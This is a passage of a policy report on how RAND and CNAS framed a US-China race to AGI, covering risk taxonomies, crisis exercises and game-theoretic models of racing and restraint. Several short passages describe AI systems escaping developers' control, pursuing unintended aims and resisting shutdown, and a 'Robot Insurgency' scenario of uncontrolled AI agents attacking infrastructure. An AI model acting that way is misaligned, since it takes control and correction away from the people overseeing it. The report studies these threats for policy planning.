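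The commissioners were still worried about China. Stan (2026) reports in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* that they found the Chinese military was trying to get Nvidia's best chips for its AI systems, and that Chinese firms were using such chips remotely in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The commissioners also judged that China still had substantially less computing power than the United States, "largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips".

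## How did RAND bring AGI into national-security planning?

The review commission wanted a programme to acquire AGI but said little about what AGI would do once acquired. Researchers at RAND spent much of 2025 on that question. They sorted the dangers into five problems, took the list to the Senate, and had current and former officials rehearse AGI crises. They told Washington to take seriously the possibility that being first would matter a great deal. They did not tell it to race, but anyone who already wanted a race could use their advice to argue for one.

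### From an initiative to a Center

The Pentagon was used to taking RAND's advice on large questions. In *Future Threats and Some Considerations for the Next U.S. National Defense Strategy*, Germanovich, Tarini and Riley (2021) write that RAND supported the "framing, shaping, and implementation" of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which sets the Pentagon's priorities. Staff at RAND's research centre for the army were already assessing the threat from China in *Preparing for Major Challenges to National Security* (2018).

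Jason Matheny, who had worked on Schmidt's commission and in the Biden White House, was RAND's president when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) said he was kept up at night by the use of AI to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons against which there are no reliable defences. He feared that the models involved would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology and chips. This is an argument for guarding the technology whether or not anyone is racing to AGI.

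RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative that December, weeks after Biden's executive order on AI, to which it had contributed. Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's division for global and emerging risks, and his colleague Joel Predd wrote in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that the initiative's purpose was to work out how the American government should respond if AGI emerged. They gave no date for AGI, but called it a "technically credible possibility" and argued that a country which assumed otherwise would have no ideas ready if it came. Michael Kuiken had similarly defended the review commission's Manhattan Project proposal as insurance against a surprise. RAND's work cost much less, since it consisted of studies and contingency plans.

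By the end of 2025 the initiative had become the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. RAND's web page *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes the centre's work as independently initiated and funded by operating income and philanthropic gifts. So although RAND's long service to the Pentagon helped its researchers get a hearing, the Pentagon had not commissioned their work on AGI.

### The five problems

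Mitre and Predd published their list in February 2025, and Mitre condensed it for the Senate a month later. Mitre (2025) began *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* by asking what the government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones.

The first problem is that AGI might suddenly give someone a "wonder weapon". Mitre's example was a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate in kind. Mitre called this a "splendid first strike", a term nuclear strategists use for an attack that destroys an enemy's entire ability to retaliate. A country with such a weapon could upset the military balance in important regions. Other countries would want one too and would speed up their own work.

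This part of the list most resembles the race argument and is open to the same doubts. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees that cyberspace is where AGI could most plausibly far outperform people. But militaries have already protected critical systems against human hackers, and an AGI has no reliable way into a computer cut off from outside networks. Weisiger also expects enemies to adapt. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and plain netting. Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive gap in weapons was Iraq's defeat in 1991, but Weisiger thinks AGI would give a country much less of an advantage against an advanced military than against an unprepared one.

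Mitre called the second problem "systemic shifts". AGI could change which kinds of force work best once many militaries have it. It might favour hiding over searching, or the reverse. It might also make many cheap weapons more useful than a few precise ones, or make centralised command more effective. The military that reorganised itself fastest would gain most. Mitre cited the political scientist Michael Horowitz's research on past military innovations to argue that adopting a technology well has mattered more than getting it first. If that holds for AGI, a country could develop it second and still end up stronger, which would make the argument for racing much weaker.

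Third, AGI might put weapons of mass destruction within reach of people with no expertise. It could act as a "malicious mentor", explaining each step and fitting the advice to the person's situation. Mitre cautioned that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building it. But other technologies are making the practical work easier, and AI agents might do some of it themselves. A terrorist would need only access to a model good enough for this, not ownership of the world's best.

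An AGI might also act on its own. Mitre imagined one with advanced programming skills that escaped its developers' control and operated across the internet. It might pursue aims its designers didn't intend and, in the extreme case, resist being switched off so that it could achieve them. Mitre called this the problem of "artificial entities". Building the system first would not make a country any safer from it, and that country might be the first one harmed.

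The last problem is instability on the way to AGI. Governments might build up arms, or strike and start a war, because of what they expect a rival to gain, such as a wonder weapon, even if they are wrong. Mitre wrote in his testimony that what nations believe about AGI "could become as critical as the technology itself."

### Why easing one problem can worsen another

If Washington decided that the first problem, the wonder weapon, was the main danger and put everything into building one first, it would reduce its exposure to that problem but worsen the fourth and fifth. Katzke and Futerman warned that such a race makes both a loss of control and a rival's attack more likely.

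Other items on the list conflict in similar ways. Wide access to powerful models would help the armed forces and their suppliers adopt AI quickly, but it would also help would-be terrorists. Tight secrecy would make theft harder and leave Beijing unsure how far the Americans had got. Cooperation with China against runaway AI might require each side to reveal methods it would rather keep secret, or to slow down when it thought it was ahead.

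Mitre offered the five problems as a rubric for judging the Pentagon's next defence strategy. The rubric is useful because a strategy that dealt only with the first problem would plainly fail it. But he did not say how much each problem should count, and most of the disagreement about racing is over that. Someone who thinks a wonder weapon is likely and runaway AI is far-fetched can accept the whole list and still want to race.

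### What the Senate and the press heard

Mitre testified on 25 March 2025 to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, at a hearing on how the Pentagon could use AI in cyber operations. Only two of the subcommittee's nine members attended. According to the hearing record, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), chairman Mike Rounds opened by asking for partners outside the Pentagon who moved at "breakneck speed". He pointed to DeepSeek and warned that without decisive action the United States would soon be the one trying to catch up.

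The next witness, Dan Tadross of Scale AI, gave the senators a simpler account than Mitre had. He described the race with China as "neck and neck", with the United States ahead on computing power, China ahead on data and the two level on algorithms. He said China had spent at least $1.2 billion on labelling data the year before, while the United States had spent less than $100 million. Scale AI sells data services to the Pentagon, so it stood to gain if the senators chose to close that gap.

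Mitre shortened his statement when he read it aloud, keeping the sentence about adoption mattering more than being first but dropping the one about perceptions and the warning that an AGI might resist being switched off. Rounds asked him how the country could advance AI without neglecting the dangers. According to Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarises congressional hearings, Mitre recommended that officials learn what the technology could do, look for uses in national security, and prepare for contingencies. When Jacky Rosen, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, asked about guardrails, Mitre stressed the value of benchmarks but declined to recommend any regulation.

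In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre was more specific. He included "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" among the uses worth looking for, and both a loss of control and a Chinese lead among the contingencies. Looking for a wonder weapon is the clearest encouragement to compete in his advice, although the search could also show that no such weapon is possible.

Press coverage narrowed the message further. The Washington Times (2025) opened its story with RAND's warning that lawmakers must prepare for the sudden arrival of "wonder weapons" in cyberspace. It also covered the balance of power and AI systems that escape control, but left out Mitre's point about adoption and the danger that the race itself might cause a war. In the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity, *Senate panel sees opportunity for accelerating use of artificial intelligence* (Weber, 2025) led with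 legislation to help the Pentagon adopt AI faster against Chinese cyberattacks, including the "implementation-first" approach that Tadross had proposed. Mitre had given the senators five problems, including AI beyond human control and a dangerous race, but a newspaper reader could easily have concluded only that the United States needed to move faster.

### Rehearsing the day after AGI

RAND's researchers doubted that the government would do much about AGI in advance and expected crises to change policy. So they adapted an older RAND method into the "Day After AGI" exercises, to find out what officials would want to have ready. The team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by autumn 2025, according to Girven, a RAND researcher, and the Center now reports hundreds.

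One of the *Infinite Potential* reports (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present. The players hear about a crisis, discuss options and agree on advice. The crisis then changes, and they repeat the process. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts later look for the judgements that shaped it most.

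"Two Moonshots" is the scenario closest to the race argument. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six sessions of it in their *Infinite Potential* report. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support. The players must advise the president on what to do.

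Many participants wanted to help American companies with capital and looser energy rules, and some considered giving them access to sensitive or classified data. But they disagreed about how far to go, depending on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would cut short the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that might make a crisis with China harder to contain. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Those who put safety first were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

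Six conversations among invited guests can't show that belief in a first-mover advantage causes aggression, since people who already favour a hard line on China may find such an advantage easier to believe in. Still, the finding fits the logic of the race argument, and it suggests that officials could reach very different decisions from the same intelligence. The players recognised this problem and wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a company's claim to have AGI was true and whether the advantage would last.

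The scenario also assumes that Beijing has decided to race for AGI, a claim the review commission had failed to demonstrate in public. That assumption is legitimate in an exercise meant to show what people would do if something happened, but it means "Two Moonshots" provides no evidence about whether China is racing.

Smith and colleagues ran a very different scenario, "Robot Insurgency", four times from spring 2025. It begins with a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading around the world. RAND invited people from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, and the former officials among them included deputy secretaries. But 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND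 and elsewhere, and one session had only one participant from government. The findings therefore reflect the views of think tank researchers at least as much as those of officials.

The players' responses depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. In both cases they wanted tougher infrastructure, which would be useful whoever was to blame. But they could hardly confront China and seek its help at the same time, and this is the most practical example of the conflict between the five problems. Even a government that cares only about beating China therefore has good reason to want better ways of tracing an attack and a working channel of communication with Beijing.

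Later sessions have moved further from the contest with China. The *Infinite Potential* report on "Viral Uplift" (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants, built around the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to design.

### Cooperation, and the quarrel over speed

In an August 2025 RAND paper, Michael Chase and William Marcellino examined the Chinese side of the five problems. They thought that AGI could raise the risk of conflict if either the United States or China achieved it, but that it could also give both countries reasons to reduce risks together. In its newsletter, RAND quoted their conclusion that some cooperation would probably leave both "better positioned to avoid undesirable outcomes." They thought cooperation would take careful diplomacy, and they wanted that diplomacy to begin right away, while there was still time to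 build a basis for cooperation.

The United States and China have the clearest shared interest in stopping terrorists and runaway AI, since neither gains from a pandemic or from software that nobody controls. Their shared interest is much weaker with wonder weapons, because a government that believes it is about to get one has little reason to bargain. Aschenbrenner raised this objection to a safety treaty. Chase and Marcellino's case is therefore strongest if talks start before either side thinks it is close to such a weapon.

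A month later RAND and Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers by outside scholars and one RAND researcher. The editors included Mitre, Predd and Horowitz. The contributors disagree most sharply about speed.

Sarah Kreps thinks the dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when neither side knows what the other has or intends, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. She also expects AGI to help governments predict events and avoid misunderstandings. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks the speed itself is the danger. He sees companies already cutting corners on safety and security under competitive pressure, and he expects the same mistakes to do more damage once AI can do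 most economically valuable work on a computer, which he forecasts will happen by 2027.

Kreps offers perhaps the most original reason for racing in any of RAND's publications on the subject, because it is based on stability and does not require America to win. But her argument requires the race to be transparent as well as fast, and a fast race may not be transparent, because a company or government that fears losing its lead tends to hide its work. The editors similarly say that the outcome of the dispute will probably depend on whether competition makes openness less likely. Unless somebody can show how rivals would keep each other informed while racing, Brundage has the stronger argument.

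James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AGI would free any country from the fear of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to find and disable nearly every weapon, could not test the plan under real conditions, and would face decoys, random movements and systems cut off from networks. Fearon worries more about AGI helping small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine societies from within. His argument contradicts Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead in superintelligence would probably defeat a nuclear deterrent. If Fearon is right, even a large lead would not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage over China.

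Karl Mueller of RAND replies, in effect, that a government may still attack to prevent a disarming strike it wrongly believes is close. He groups the ways to avert such an attack into three: making it unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, and offering the other side something to make peace more attractive. Threats to retaliate are hard to make credible when sabotage or a cyberattack might leave no clear culprit.

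Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think arms control would fail for AI because military and civilian systems are so alike that inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance through special hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets. The scheme would leave rivals free to compete, but it depends on Washington and Beijing agreeing to make some of their most valuable systems easier to identify.

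### Compete, or prepare to survive the race?

RAND's researchers have never settled on one policy. Chorev and Predd (2025) argued in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, published in Foreign Affairs in July, that Washington should find steps to "mitigate risks and turbocharge U.S. competitiveness." An official could read that as an instruction to do either. One of RAND's formal models suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until countries have some way to coordinate, though RAND presents this as a danger to overcome.

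The work published in 2026 leans further towards caution. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people can enjoy the benefits of AI only if they keep real control over their own affairs, and that this requires enough stability between rival powers. A month later, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) directly challenged the race argument in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They call an all-out race, driven by belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, a serious danger to American security.

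They propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A rival's breakthrough would then be survivable and an attack less tempting. The idea comes from the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It has the advantage of not requiring a forecast of when AGI will arrive. But it would be a poor choice if a lead in AGI grew faster than defences could adapt, which would also mean that those who believe in a decisive advantage were right.

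*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also argues for resilience, but treats it as a core part of how a country competes. That case may be easier to make to senators who begin a hearing by asking for breakneck speed.

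## Do RAND's models say that racing to AGI is rational?

Researchers at RAND have built several formal models of the race to AGI, in which racing is rational only under certain conditions. In the most explicit model, racing is rational if being first is worth much more than being second and the added danger from racing is small by comparison. The researchers did not try to measure whether either condition holds.

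### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised the game in 1950, and another mathematician, Albert Tucker, later named it the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two partners in crime in separate rooms, where each can stay silent or betray the other. Each gets one year in prison if both stay silent, and five years if both betray. If only one betrays, he goes free and his partner gets ten years. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying, whatever his partner does, so both betray, like the two racing states in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, and serve five years instead of one.

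In the prisoner's dilemma, betrayal is a dominant strategy, meaning a player's best choice whatever the other does. Mutual betrayal is also the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Each prisoner would betray even if he knew his partner would stay silent, so distrust doesn't explain the dilemma, though people often say it does. If the AGI race has this structure, even proof that China was holding back would not give the United States a reason to do the same.

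### A race between two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when it does. In their game two countries each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of AGI development and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risks. Neither can choose to stop. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

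- **A** is the value of getting AGI first, including the benefits of putting it to use across the economy.
- **B** is the value of coming second and adopting AGI after the other country has developed it.
- **x** is the chance that a country at the baseline pace gets AGI first against one that accelerates. It is less than a half. When both go at the same pace, each has an even chance.
- **c** is a cost that both countries bear if either one accelerates. It stands for catastrophes such as an AI that nobody controls, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

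Abraham and colleagues give formulas but no numbers, so the figures in this table are illustrative, with A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25.

| What the countries choose | Payoff to one of them | If c = 10 | If c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline pace | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates and its rival doesn't | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 70 | 50 |
| Its rival accelerates and it doesn't | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 30 | 10 |
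| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 30 |

Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x if its rival keeps to the baseline pace, and from x to 0.5 if its rival accelerates. The chance rises by 0.5 − x in both cases, and finishing first instead of second is worth an extra A − B. The gain from accelerating is therefore always (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 20 in the example.

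The cost of accelerating does depend on the rival. If the rival is holding back, acceleration brings on the cost c, which neither country would otherwise have paid. If the rival is already accelerating, both will pay c anyway, and a second racer adds nothing to it. Accelerating is therefore always the best reply to a rival that accelerates, as long as A is greater than B. It is the best reply to a rival that holds back only if

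(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When c is 10, the gain of 20 is larger than c. If a country expects its rival to hold back, it gets 70 by accelerating and 60 by holding back. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it gets 50 by accelerating and 30 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back.

When c is 30, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too (60 rather than 50). If it expects its rival to race, it still does better by racing (30 rather than 10). Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are now both stable, and both countries prefer mutual restraint. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

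On the same figures, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than two-thirds. Accelerating always gains it 20, but it also loses 30 if the rival would have held back, so the threshold is 20 in 30. If that loss, c, were 100, the threshold would be one in five.

The paper's title names only one of these two outcomes, and an official who read only the title could easily think the paper endorses the race argument. *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the RAND newsletter item that introduced the paper to policy readers, described both outcomes.

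### How likely must a catastrophe be?

The quantity c combines how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, separates the two. Suppose winning the race to superintelligence is worth W, the harm from losing control of it is D, and the chance of losing control is q. A country that builds superintelligence while its rival refrains has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD. If neither builds it, the payoff is zero. So the country has no reason to break an agreement not to build it once q exceeds W/(W + D).

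The chance of losing control has to exceed 50 percent if losing control is as bad as winning is good, but only 10 percent if it is nine times as bad. The philosopher notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 percent or more. One reader of the post replied that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning about as much as he fears catastrophe. The objection is reasonable because the game depends on leaders' actual preferences, which nobody has measured either.

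The two models also define restraint differently, which matters for diplomacy. In the post, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so no country loses the race. The fear of losing can make a government doubt its rival, but it doesn't tempt a government to cheat on a rival it trusts. In the RAND game, restraint means that both countries keep developing AGI carefully, and one of them still comes second. The fear of losing does tempt a country to cheat in that game, because B is part of the gain from accelerating. An agreement to pause might therefore be easier to keep than an agreement to be careful, though both governments would have to give up much more.

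### Verification and repeated play

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two governments could act on a shared interest in cooperation only if they had ways to share information and verify each other's commitments. This follows directly in the coordination game, where a country that can check on its rival can become confident enough to hold back. Verification would not help in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because each country would accelerate whatever the other did.

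Repeated play can change this, since a country that cheats now may be punished for it later. Repetition doesn't help if both countries know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the final round, so both cheat then. That removes any reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. If the end is uncertain and the players care enough about the future, cooperation can last.

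AGI makes the usual theory harder to apply because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore give each round a probability p that AGI does not arrive. Until it does, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. In one strategy they examine, called "grim trigger," both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good.

If those interim returns are left aside, their condition for the agreement to hold simplifies to

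c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

A country that cheats gets ahead only if AGI arrives in the same round. After that the rival has caught up, but the danger remains. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the gain was 20 and the loss was 10. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, cheating gains only 2 on average, and the two countries can keep an agreement that would have collapsed if the game had only one round. If the chance is 70 percent, cheating gains 14 on average and they can't keep it.

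Cooperation is easier if two cautious countries earn more from ordinary AI in the interim than two hasty ones do. It is harder if a country that accelerates alone makes a great deal of money before anyone responds.

In practice, a round lasts as long as it takes one government to notice that the other has cheated and to react. Better inspection shortens the round and so lowers the chance that AGI arrives before the cheating is caught. This is the paper's most useful result, though the paper doesn't put it in these terms. It also partly supports Aschenbrenner's objection that breaking out of a treaty would be too easy, because just before an intelligence explosion, even a few months of undetected cheating might be enough. An agreement made while AGI is still distant is much more likely to work.

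Root (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root also begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but lets the players sabotage each other. Cooperation would give both economies the most growth, yet mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse.

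Repetition thus makes cooperation possible in one RAND paper and adds to the rivalry in another. The two results are compatible because punishment deters cheating only if the victim is still strong enough to punish in the next round. If a cheat can use its advantage to disarm the victim, repetition mainly gives each side more occasions to worry about being the victim. Root finds an opening for cooperation only after adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation, and AI systems pursuing unintended aims. So in Root's game, as in Abraham and colleagues', the two countries have a good reason to cooperate only when they face a large enough common danger.

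### When does a lead last?

Whether the danger is large enough depends partly on A − B, the gap between first and second place. If leads in AI tend to erode, the gap is small and there is little to gain from racing. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) examines what would make a lead last.

Suppose a country is two years ahead. If imitation closes a quarter of the gap each year, the lead will shrink to about six months after five years. If being ahead instead helps the country widen the gap by a quarter each year, the lead will grow to about six years over the same period. An observer in the first year would see the same two-year lead in both cases. Sytsma calls the widening case a decisive economic advantage when it gradually leaves the follower with no policy that could restore the balance. The term is an economic counterpart to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but it describes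 a capacity to dominate, whether or not the leader intends to use it.

Sytsma's model tracks the gaps between a leading country and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it. It counts AI as labour, so for each human worker a country has 1 + ηa workers' worth of labour, where a is the number of AI agents in use per person and η is an agent's productivity relative to a person's. With ten agents per person, each half as productive as a human, a country has six times the labour of its people alone. Population then no longer limits output, and the country that can run the most AI can pull away.

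This can feed on itself in three ways. Better AI may speed up AI research, the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner described. Wide use of AI may produce data that improve the models, which leads to wider use. Or the income from AI may pay for more chips and data centres, which bring in more income. In the third case, a leader could keep its advantage even if rivals copied its models freely, because they would lack the hardware to run them at the same scale.

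In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter essay with the same title as the report, Sytsma reports the results of 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. A lead counted as decisive when the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. The leader gained a decisive lead in 40 to 60 percent of the simulations, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how fast capital adjusted. AI that improves AI contributed in 96 percent of those cases. In 82 simulations the leader gained a decisive lead without it, nearly always by accumulating hardware. The median time to a decisive lead was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

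These percentages are the share of Sytsma's chosen combinations of assumptions that produced a lasting lead, not the odds of one in the real world. A different set of combinations would have given different percentages. Sytsma presents the results as an account of how such economies behave, not as a forecast, and states the main simplifications: AI can do all human work, there are no third countries, and the model measures income, not military power. Sytsma also assumes that developers can deploy AGI reliably and never lose control of it. The study is therefore informative about A − B but not about c, and a government needs both to decide whether to race.

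One finding is that a leader might gain a decisive advantage by deploying AI more widely than its rival, even if it isn't the first to develop the best models. Sytsma points out that China is good at deployment and at building infrastructure, so export controls aimed at the most advanced models may be necessary but not enough.

A follower can still prevent a decisive lead if it acts early. Sytsma tested a policy of slowing the leader's research and limiting its ability to expand, starting once the leader had five times the follower's income. The policy prevented a decisive lead in over 90 percent of the cases driven by accumulation, but in only 12 percent of those driven by an intelligence explosion. Weak early action worked better than strong late action. This is good economic advice, but it would also give a government that believed it a reason to move against a rival before knowing whether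 the rival's lead would last.

### Making second place survivable

Such expectations worry Frelinger and Mueller, who proposed the "AGI Rideout" strategy of making American AI harder to cripple and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller explains that an AI race leads to war only if leaders become more willing to use force and then judge that force will serve them. Both depend on what leaders believe, whether or not it is true. A government convinced that its rival was about to gain permanent dominance might attack data centres, chip factories or researchers. A country that already had AGI might also attack to stay ahead.

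Frelinger and Mueller draw on what stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. While bombers stood in the open at a few known bases, a surprise attack might have destroyed most of a country's nuclear force, so each side had reason to fear waiting too long in a crisis. Missiles in submarines and hardened silos reduced that fear, because enough would survive to hit back.

The philosopher's forum post includes a game that shows why this helps. Two nuclear powers each get 0 if neither strikes. If only one strikes, it gets −2 because its victim retaliates, and the victim gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4. Neither wants to strike a peaceful rival, but each would rather strike than wait if it expects an attack, because striking would destroy some of the enemy's weapons. If both forces were perfectly safe from attack, striking first would no longer reduce the damage, so even a frightened government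 would have no reason to do it. This doesn't require the countries to trust each other or sign an agreement.

Mueller's list of defences for AI includes spare capacity in allied countries, concealment, the means to rebuild quickly, and supply chains without a single point of failure. The protection has to fit the target, since walls that shield a data centre from missiles don't protect software from hackers or researchers from assassination or bribery. Mueller acknowledges that a country pays most of the cost in advance and that an attacker can look for whatever it left unprotected. Cyberattacks are also cheap, so an enemy may try them even when they will probably fail.

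Resilience would also change the payoffs in Abraham and colleagues' game. Coming second is less bad for a country that can withstand what the winner does with AGI, so B rises. In the example with c = 10, when B rises from 20 to 70, the gain from accelerating falls from 20 to 7.5, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. American resilience would also shrink China's prize, because a lead over a country that can withstand it is worth less. But the United States would still have to be more than 75 percent confident of Chinese restraint before it held back. Resilience makes an understanding with Beijing possible but doesn't provide that confidence. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another essay from RAND's AGI centre, therefore combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

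Frelinger and Mueller do not ask American companies to slow down, which should make their strategy easier to accept in Washington. It also makes the strategy weaker against accidents and runaway AI than against war, although tougher infrastructure would also help somewhat against a rogue system.

### Two equal countries, one finish line, known payoffs

Governments do not choose the pace of AI research in the way Abraham and colleagues assume. Abraham and colleagues treat each country as a single player that guides its companies, though they note that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had pushed the company's AI team towards 60-hour weeks to win the race. Companies compete with domestic as well as foreign rivals. A government can end a domestic prisoner's dilemma by regulating every player, but no authority can do this for the United States and China. A government's promise to another government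 is only as reliable as its control over its own industry. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control an AGI built by an American company. In that case they would have less to fear from an American victory, but also less reason to trust an American promise.

The two countries are also unequal. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI and concludes that this lead is probably large enough for the United States to slow down. Suppose, in the example, that the United States has an 80 percent chance of being first when both countries go at the same pace, and that a country accelerating alone can shift the odds by only 10 percentage points. The gain from accelerating then falls from 20 to 8 for both countries.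 With c at 10, neither would want to race against a rival that held back. The lead would matter less if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, and Parrack considers both possibilities.

The race also may not have a single finish line. In the RAND game, one country gets AGI in a single event, and A covers everything that follows from inventing and using it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that inventing AGI and using it could be separate contests, and Jackson describes five AI races rather than one. Mueller thinks China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first, stealing what it could of their research and then putting the technology to better use. For China, B could then be at least as large as A, and it would have no reason to accelerate, whatever the United States did. If China held back, racing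 would make sense for the United States only if the gain from it exceeded c.

The payoffs are also unknown. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same benefits and risks, but players in RAND's own crisis exercises disagreed about whether being first would matter much. Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence is durable, which implies a smaller prize, and that even a country with a spectacularly productive arms industry could not conquer or coerce a nuclear-armed North Korea. Someone persuaded by Fearon will put A − B much lower than someone persuaded by Aschenbrenner, and they will reach opposite conclusions from the same formula.

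The result that a country should always race against a racer also depends on c being the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this among the simplifications that would change the game if dropped. Suppose the cost is 10 if one country cuts corners but 40 if both do, because two hasty projects are more likely to cause an accident or a war. A country facing a rival that accelerates now gets 20 by joining in and 30 by holding back, so it should hold back. Against a cautious rival, it still prefers to accelerate, for 70 instead of 60. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A government in that game gains by convincing its rival that it will race regardless, but if both governments try this, they may both end up racing and get 20 each, the worst outcome for either.

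## What did the Center for a New American Security say about an AGI contest with China?

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a China specialist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considered what reaching AGI first would be worth, a question RAND's game theorists had left open. He argued that it would be worth only what a country managed to do with AGI, but he still wanted Washington to rehearse ways of stopping China from getting there. His colleagues had already given other answers, and one CNAS commentary had advised the government to stop talking about AGI.

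### A think tank with officials from both parties

CNAS has ties to both parties, so its authors can expect a hearing whichever one is in power. Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell founded it in 2007, and both soon took senior posts in the Obama administration. Richard Fontaine, its longtime chief executive, had advised the Republican senator John McCain. Among its AI authors, Stokes served on Joe Biden's vice-presidential staff and, according to CNAS, also worked for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. David Feith, who writes for CNAS about Taiwan's importance to AI, served in Trump's State Department.

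CNAS takes no position of its own. It states in a notice at the front of *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) that its publications reflect the views of their authors alone, so they contain several views on AGI. CNAS still shapes the range of views by choosing whom to employ and what to publish, and its authors on AI mostly assume that the United States should stay ahead of China.

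CNAS's researchers come closest to agreeing about chips. Janet Egan, deputy director of the technology programme, has argued with Michelle Nie that Washington should restrict chip-making equipment as well as chips. Besides limiting the chips China can buy today, this would limit the chips it can make for years afterwards. Egan and James Sanders also criticised Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, which they thought threatened a key American advantage. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a roundup of its work on China, summarises both pieces.

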